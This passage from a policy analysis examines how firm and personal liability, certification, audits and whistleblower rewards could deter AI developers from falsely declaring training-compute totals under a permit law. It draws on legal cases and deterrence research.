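There are three good replies to the objection. First, nobody can serve a prison sentence or a professional ban on an executive's behalf. Second, the law can prohibit a developer from paying an executive's penalty. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already generally lets a company indemnify an executive only for conduct in good faith. Third, insurance usually excludes deliberate fraud, including by executives, but often only after a final court ruling, so an executive who settles may still be covered.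 A permit law should therefore require executives to pay penalties themselves in settlements too. It is harder to stop a developer from giving executives extra shares, although the authority could make them return any bonus or shares they earned from the undeclared run.

### Blaming juniors and filing too cautiously

An AI company under investigation has a reason to blame a junior engineer. The US Justice Department tried to prevent this with its 2015 "Yates Memo", which gave companies credit for cooperation only if they disclosed all the individual misconduct. Even so, prosecutors may find it easier to prove that an engineer mislabelled a training job than that an executive encouraged it.

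The law can reduce this risk by making liability depend on each person's authority. An employee who followed an order and promptly reported it to the permit authority could have a complete defence. The law could also require the developer to record who approved each change to the total, so that investigators could trace a deleted restart to the manager who asked for the deletion.

Personal liability may also make honest people too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell warn that if courts sometimes punish employees who took proper care, employees may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities. An officer might refuse to sign any declaration, delay it for months or insist that the developer stop at 0.8 × 10^26 operations when its permit allows 1.0 × 10^26. The lost computing matters, particularly if the exemption was for medical research.

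A clear list of required checks would help, since an officer who had completed them would know they were safe from liability. The law could also accept a range instead of a single figure, as long as the officer explained it. Some caution is useful when the permit has a hard cap, because the authority can ask about a slightly high estimate but may never learn of an overrun if the estimate is low.

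### When nobody knows the whole truth

In a large company, the knowledge that makes a declaration false may be divided among several people. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known American decision on this problem. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, made 31 withdrawals above that limit at one branch, each time using several cheques that were individually for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until after it received a subpoena in 1985.

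The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank counted as knowing the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

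The offence also required wilfulness, so adding up knowledge was not enough. The prosecution could prove wilfulness by showing that an employee had deliberately failed to file a report, or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence of both. A teller testified that a head teller had knowingly skipped a report because McDonough was a good customer, and staff had suspected that he was trying to avoid the rule.

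A similar case could arise over a training permit if a lawyer knows that abandoned restarts count towards the total, an engineer knows that one took place, and neither tells the other. A court following the First Circuit's approach would treat the developer as knowing both facts, even though no employee knows that the declared total is false.

The Bank of New England objected that this rule punishes poor communication as dishonesty. In the Science Applications case of 2010, a different appeals court refused to let the government prove knowledge under the False Claims Act by combining what separate employees knew. Collective knowledge is easier to defend as a basis for a civil penalty on the company, which could have brought the lawyer and the engineer together. It can't justify sending anyone to prison, because no individual had all of the knowledge.

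### Officers who should have prevented it

American law sometimes punishes senior managers for violations they neither committed nor knew about. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and prosecutors charged both Acme and Park under a food safety law. Park said he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 per count.

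The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Under the responsible officer doctrine, it was enough that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. If an officer claims to have been powerless to prevent the violation and offers some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power.

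Delegating the work didn't protect Park, partly because he had been warned. In April 1970, about a year and a half before the first Baltimore inspection, the Food and Drug Administration had written to him about similar problems in Philadelphia, and mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. An executive who learned that mislabelled jobs had distorted one declaration would likewise have trouble defending the next one by saying they had trusted the labels.

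Three dissenting justices accepted a standard close to negligence, but thought the trial judge had effectively told jurors to convict Park if they considered him responsible, without explaining what "responsible" meant. A permit law could avoid that criticism by listing what an officer must do.

Park concerned a statute that did not require awareness of wrongdoing, so the doctrine wouldn't let prosecutors convict an unaware executive of knowingly making a false statement. But courts have allowed prison sentences under it. In United States v. DeCoster (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. Samuel Buell, a law professor at Duke University, argues that directing incentives at managers is even more important, but harder to get right, when they did not personally commit the offence. For a careless officer, a fine or a ban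 from signing further declarations would be more proportionate than prison.

Other statutes require more involvement. In the United States, *22 USC 3105* enforces a duty to report information about international investment. When a company wilfully fails to report, any officer, director, employee or agent who "knowingly participates" faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. This wording would cover a manager who knowingly helped a developer to hide a training run illegally. It wouldn't cover one who was merely careless, unlike the Singaporean clause on officers whose "act or default" led to an offence. The U.S. wording could also cover a junior employee acting under orders, which is another reason to protect those who report such orders.

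Certification can connect the two approaches. Like the certificates under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it makes a named person responsible for finding out whether the declaration is true. The lawyer would certify the counting method, the engineers would certify the logs, and a senior officer would certify that someone had applied the method to the logs. That officer should have the power to inspect the logs and stop the training run. Otherwise a developer could have someone with no power sign the certificate and take the blame.

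### What may be different at AI developers

None of these theories was built for AI developers, so applying them to frontier training involves some inference.

A company cannot easily punish a founder who controls it. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry most of the votes, so other shareholders could not remove him over a false declaration. Firm liability still costs such founders money by lowering the value of their shares, but it does not expose them to dismissal. Personal liability is therefore probably more useful for founders who control their companies than for managers whom an independent board can dismiss.

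Employees paid in shares bear part of the cost of a fine on the firm, but they also gain from a better model, even if nobody discovers that the firm lied. Personal fines also deter wealthy people less. A founder with 2% of a developer would gain $200 million if a hidden run raised the developer's value by $10 billion. A $5 million fine would not change the founder's decision to hide the run, but a few years in prison might.

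Competition probably makes both problems worse. If rivals want to hire a company's researchers, the company may hesitate to dismiss one for declaring a false total, and the researcher has less to fear from dismissal. Managers may also value a training run far more than a normal business would if they expect whichever company first reaches a certain capability to stay ahead. But rivals also have a reason to report each other, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of old training runs with them.

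### Who could be liable in versions A and B

Suppose the permit law has three penalties: a no-fault penalty on the developer for any false total, a civil penalty for an officer who certifies a false total without doing the required checks, and prison for anyone who knowingly takes part in a false declaration.

| Who | Version A: deliberate undercount | Version B: good-faith mistake |
|---|---|---|
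| The developer | Liable, with a larger penalty for the deliberate lie | Liable for the no-fault penalty |
| Staff who chose to leave out the two items | Prison possible | No personal liability if they believed the method was right |
| A manager who approved the total despite a warning | Prison possible if the manager knew it was false | The same, but a warning would also cast doubt on the good faith |
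| The certifying officer, if unaware of the error | Civil penalty if the officer skipped the checks | The same |
| A chief executive who neither signed nor knew | Not liable without a responsible officer rule | The same |

American law already covers much of version A. Prosecutors could charge the staff who knew about the lie under section 1001, the general statute on false statements to federal officials. They could normally charge the developer too, because a company is liable for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even if they broke company policy. An engineer who counted all three items correctly and passed on the true total before a manager deleted two of them would have committed no crime, and would be the obvious person for investigators to interview.

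In version B, both the individuals and the developer would usually have a good defence to a criminal charge. The developer's defence could weaken if its lawyers had understood that the permit required restarts to be counted while its engineers knew that one had taken place. A court that followed the First Circuit might then decide that the developer knew the total was false, but prosecutors would still have to prove wilfulness under section 1001. The no-fault penalty would apply without proof of knowledge or wilfulness. The officer's liability would be much simpler to decide, because it would depend on whether anyone had compared the declared total with the permit and the logs before the officer signed.

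## What studies show about penalties and truthful reporting

Experiments on pollution and tax have shown that people and companies report more truthfully when someone can check their figures against another source. Research on ordinary crime suggests that making an already severe punishment harsher does little more to deter people. The evidence on making executives sign for a company's figures is mixed. The evidence on paying informants is encouraging but comes mostly from health care and securities fraud. None of these studies covered AI developers, which are few in number, train frontier models rarely and have far more at stake than a typical taxpayer or factory.

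### Severe punishment and likely punishment

*Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed research on police, prison and capital punishment. Studies consistently found that a stronger police presence deterred crime, while lengthening already long sentences had a modest effect at most. In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin argued that the chance of being caught matters more than the punishment that follows, and identified five studies of the threat of prison as convincing.

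| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| People who owed court fines faced a short time in jail if they didn't pay | The threat was a powerful incentive to pay |
| Californians with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third | Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with only one |
| Offenders with guns in Richmond, Virginia, faced much longer federal sentences | No apparent effect |
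| Young people in Florida turned 18 and came under the adult courts | Almost no change in offending |
| Young American men reached the age for adult courts, and thought jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points more likely | No convincing change in the crimes they reported committing |

Of the five studies, the fine-payment study, a randomised trial, examines the situation closest to a missing declaration. The court knew who owed money and could see at once who had not paid. A permit authority can also see at once when a permit holder misses a deadline, so a moderate penalty that always follows may be enough. A false total is harder to notice, so the same penalty would be much less certain.

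The size of a penalty can still matter despite these results. Nagin argues that each additional year of prison deters less than the one before, but that being caught must still lead to something unpleasant. A $1 million fine for a lie worth $100 million is so small that raising it could make a large difference. Research on 25-year sentences therefore doesn't justify a fine that a developer would hardly notice.

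### Punishing and inspecting companies

Nagin's evidence concerns street crime, and companies may respond differently. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) pooled research on laws, punishments and regulation aimed at corporate crime. It found 265 eligible studies, but most of its averages rest on fewer than ten studies. Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence and only four were statistically significant.

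The main results for companies come from studies that compared them at one point in time. Positive numbers mean less crime.

| What the studies examined | Results pooled | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 10 | Correlation of 0.08 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | Correlation of −0.06 | No |
| Regulatory policy, comparing two groups | 8 | 0.87 standard deviations | Yes |
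| Several measures at once | 6 | Correlation of 0.11 | Yes |

The result for punishment is only weak evidence that it fails, because the 95% confidence interval, −0.02 to 0.18, includes both no effect and a useful one. Simpson and colleagues point out that corporate offenders are usually unlikely to be caught and that fines are often smaller than the harm. Most of this research therefore measures the effect of weak penalties. It can't show what would happen if a government set fines high enough to make lying unprofitable on average.

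The two results for regulatory policy contradict each other, possibly because agencies inspect the worst companies most often, which would make inspections appear to increase crime. Nagin criticised early prison research for a similar problem, since crime rates also influence how harshly states punish. The review's favourable results also call for some caution, because older studies and those with weaker designs tended to find stronger deterrence.

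Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analysed 80 results from 58 studies. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and that effect was inconsistent. Combinations of measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. They recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or education, alongside other measures. For a training permit, that could mean explaining the counting rules before a run, inspecting the run while it is under way and penalising false totals afterwards.

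The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the 2016 one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Several members of the review team argued in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that pooling studies is problematic when a concept is as loosely defined as corporate crime. An average across studies of price-fixing, pollution and unsafe workplaces may not apply to false declarations. In 2020 some of the same researchers published *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, a plan for an updated review that the initiative's database lists as ongoing.

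### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Experiments on reporting give clearer answers, because the researchers chose at random whom to check. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The formal penalties were severe: an auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification, and the regulator could close a plant that filed no report or broke its pollution limits. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably skipped the measurements.

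The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a new system, which made four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of such a check was 20%.
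- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate they were.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit, often with a reading just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors.

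Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Accurate reports made the threat of those penalties credible. The penalties had existed before the experiment, but the regulator could make little use of them when it distrusted the audits.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because each plant got all of them or none. There is weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

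A permit authority could copy the rules on who picks and pays the auditor without new technology. Repeating the measurements is harder, because an auditor can't recount the operations in a finished training run the way a technician can return to a chimney two weeks later and measure much the same smoke. The auditor would have to secure the usage logs during the run or rerun part of the work.

### Income that someone else also reports

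Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested how audits and the threat of audits affected more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The experiment distinguished between income that only the taxpayer reports, such as earnings from self-employment, and income that an employer or bank also reports to the tax office. People evaded a substantial share of the tax on the first kind and almost none on the second. Audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that employers or banks also reported, where there was little cheating to stop.

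NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes the low overall rate of tax evasion in advanced economies more to independent reporting of income by third parties than to any moral reluctance to cheat. In the experiment, warning people of a high chance of an audit raised substantial revenue.

A developer that rents its chips resembles an employee, because the cloud company could report the chip-hours separately. A developer with its own data centre is more like a self-employed builder, so an authority should inspect it more often. The comparison is imperfect because an employer usually has little to gain by hiding wages, whereas a cloud company may own shares in the developer or depend on it for much of its revenue. A wage slip also shows the exact figure that belongs on a tax return, but a cloud bill doesn't show which chip-hours went into which training run.

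The two experiments had very similar results, even though one involved Indian factories and the other Danish households. Neither varied the size of the penalty, so they can't show whether heavier fines would have been as effective as better checks.

### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud normally goes unnoticed. It uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after a scandal at its client Enron, which forced about a fifth of large American listed companies to find a new auditor. The new auditors, along with journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), examined Andersen's former clients unusually closely. The study counts only frauds that began before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

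To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that fraud comes to light at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, which faced more intense scrutiny. If both groups cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny catches at most one fraud in three, and fewer if the intense scrutiny also missed some.

Dyck and colleagues' actual estimate is also about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. From this they calculate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The rate depends heavily on how misconduct is defined. They estimate that 41% of companies misstate their accounts in an average year, even excluding clerical errors. *Fraud Power Laws* cites estimates that between 10% and 22% of firms misreport annually.

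The estimate holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier comparisons found that its clients had no more need to correct their accounts than similar companies did, despite Andersen's reputation. The frauds are also only alleged, because the companies settled before a court could decide whether anyone had intended to deceive.

If an AI developer faced the same one-in-three chance of being caught, the penalty needed to deter a lie worth $100 million would be about $300 million. The ends of the confidence interval give a range of $222 million to $417 million. These figures are probably too low, because one in three is an upper limit on the chance of detection and some of those caught may not pay in full.

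A one-in-three chance of detection also looks optimistic for a confidential compute total. Thousands of investors read company accounts, and short sellers and shareholders' lawyers can make money by exposing false ones. Only the authority reads a confidential declaration, so without inspections or paid informants the chance of detection could be far lower.

### Executives who sign for the figures

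The SEC rarely penalises executives over the certificates they sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) found almost no such enforcement against executives of large American companies in the S&P 500. A summary of the article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) puts the number of certification cases from 2020 to 2024 at fewer than two dozen. The SEC brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years alone.

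Steinberg and Steinberg argue that the certification rule covers negligence as well as deliberate lies, so the SEC could win such cases fairly easily. Yet it has never brought a case solely over negligent certification, and apparently only one solely over knowingly false certification. It usually adds a certification charge to a larger fraud case. A permit authority could do the same, and its certificates would then add little to the general law against false statements.

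Certificates may work despite a lack of cases, because executives may check more carefully when they have to sign. Several studies looked for signs of this in share prices. In June 2002, shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the SEC ordered the leaders of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August.

| Study | Companies | Effect on share prices |
|---|---|---|
| *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* | Those covered by the order | None, whether or not the leaders certified |
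| *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* | Those whose leaders certified | An unusual rise, on average |
| *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs* | 42 bank holding companies | A rise of 0.3% to 0.6% on the day of certification |

The studies disagree about the same event. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* concludes that investors learned nothing useful from the certificates, while *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) concludes that the certificates reassured them. In *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs*, the share price gain came mainly from banks that certified before the deadline, so investors may have been rewarding banks that seemed to have nothing to hide. A higher share price shows that investors trusted the figures, but it doesn't show whether the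 figures had become more accurate.

*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) examined company accounts and found that companies that chose to include a certificate were less likely to inflate their earnings. But honest companies may have been more willing to include one, so the result can't show what happens when the law requires every company to sign one.

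Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had to correct their accounts, comparing those just above and just below the size at which an exemption from Sarbanes-Oxley rules applied. The exempt companies replaced their chief executives more often afterwards, but the two groups did not differ in how often they replaced their finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts. Pozner and colleagues call this a "certification effect". Being subject to the full law seems to have made a company look more trustworthy, so it faced less pressure to replace its leader. A permit authority should therefore not treat a signed certificate as a reason for leniency when the total turns out to be wrong.

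Evidence is limited on whether outside checks of a company's accounting controls help. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 100 corrections of company accounts from 2022 and 2023. Controls were ineffective in 73% of the cases at companies exempt from having an auditor vouch for their controls, compared with 59% at companies that were not exempt. The sample doesn't represent all companies, and the exempt ones are smaller. With only 100 cases, the gap could also be due to chance.

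Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes a named person responsible for each main area of a firm. If a breach occurs in that area, regulators can penalise the person for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence of deterrence because the firms were giving their opinions to their own regulator.

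Surveys of managers can separate the fear of punishment from other motives, but only for hypothetical offences. In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson described cases of price-fixing, bribery, falsified sales figures and illegal pollution to business students and executives, and asked how likely they would be to do the same. The threat of punishment made little difference to people who considered an offence seriously wrong, because they would not have committed it anyway. It mattered more to those with weaker moral objections.

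People may act differently when their job is at risk than they predict in a survey. Still, the finding suggests that AI developers' staff who normally tell the truth may not see reporting a false total as wrong if they think the rules are pointless or that a less careful rival would otherwise win. Penalties would then matter even for people whose conscience usually keeps them honest.

Scher thinks that statements signed by several employees would be easy to introduce but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The research on certification gives little reason to disagree, because a certificate can identify who should have checked a figure, but someone still has to find out that the figure is false.

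### Rewards for informants

Research on rewards for informants is more encouraging. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the False Claims Act often lets informants share in the money recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Other differences between the industries could explain the gap. A false bill may also be easier for a health care worker to recognise than a false compute total would be for an engineer.

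*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis, examines successful informants' suits over Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. It estimates that settlements of about $1.9 billion led to savings of more than $18 billion, as providers stopped billing for the treatments at issue. This is some of the best evidence that informants deter fraud as well as expose it, but it comes only from suits that succeeded, and the average suit probably has a smaller effect.

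Scher reports that the SEC's whistleblower programme has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes the programme as a model for exposing secret AI projects, and expects informants and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding them. The total paid shows that large rewards persuade people to come forward, but not how many frauds the rewards prevent.

Rewards may work differently in a small industry. A hospital may have hundreds of employees who see its bills, while only a handful of engineers may know that a training run was restarted, so their employer could work out who reported it even if the authority kept the name secret. An AI developer's engineers may also earn so much in salary and stock that a typical reward would not persuade them to risk their careers. A share of a $1 million penalty would almost certainly be too little, though a share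 of a $500 million penalty might be enough.

### Few developers and rare training runs

Researchers have little enforcement of AI disclosure laws to study because the penalties are so new. Scher informally estimates that criminalising frontier AI research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative and notes that it depends on how credible enforcement is. The estimate is also about whether people would stop doing banned research, which is a different decision from whether to declare a permitted training run truthfully.

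An authority would learn slowly from its own inspections as well. Suppose a moratorium allows ten exempted runs a year, one of the ten declarations is false each year, and inspectors thoroughly examine two runs at random. They would have a one-in-five chance of examining the false one each year and a 51% chance of finding nothing in three years, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the declarations were true. The Gujarat researchers could also see that suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit, but ten declarations a year are too few to reveal such a pattern.

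Because there are so few runs, an authority could afford to inspect them all, which Gujarat's regulator could never do with the roughly 20,000 plants it oversees. If the research on certainty applies to AI developers, inspecting every run may be the cheapest way to use it. Inspectors would still miss runs for which nobody applied for a permit, and runs where they look in the right place but don't recognise what they see.

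The results from Denmark and Gujarat probably overstate how much a given amount of checking would achieve against a determined developer, because a developer can have much more money at stake. A Danish taxpayer who hides some income gains a modest sum and won't hire a team of engineers to conceal it, but a developer with $100 million or more at risk could easily pay for one.

An authority could measure part of this itself. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for testing inspectors by secretly changing something and seeing whether they report it. A cooperative developer could similarly hide unlabelled training jobs in its logs for inspectors to find. If they found 12 of 20, the authority would have a first estimate of 60% for its chance of detecting that kind of concealment, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. The authority would have to repeat the test as methods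 of concealment changed, and the results would not cover methods the cooperative developer had not thought of.
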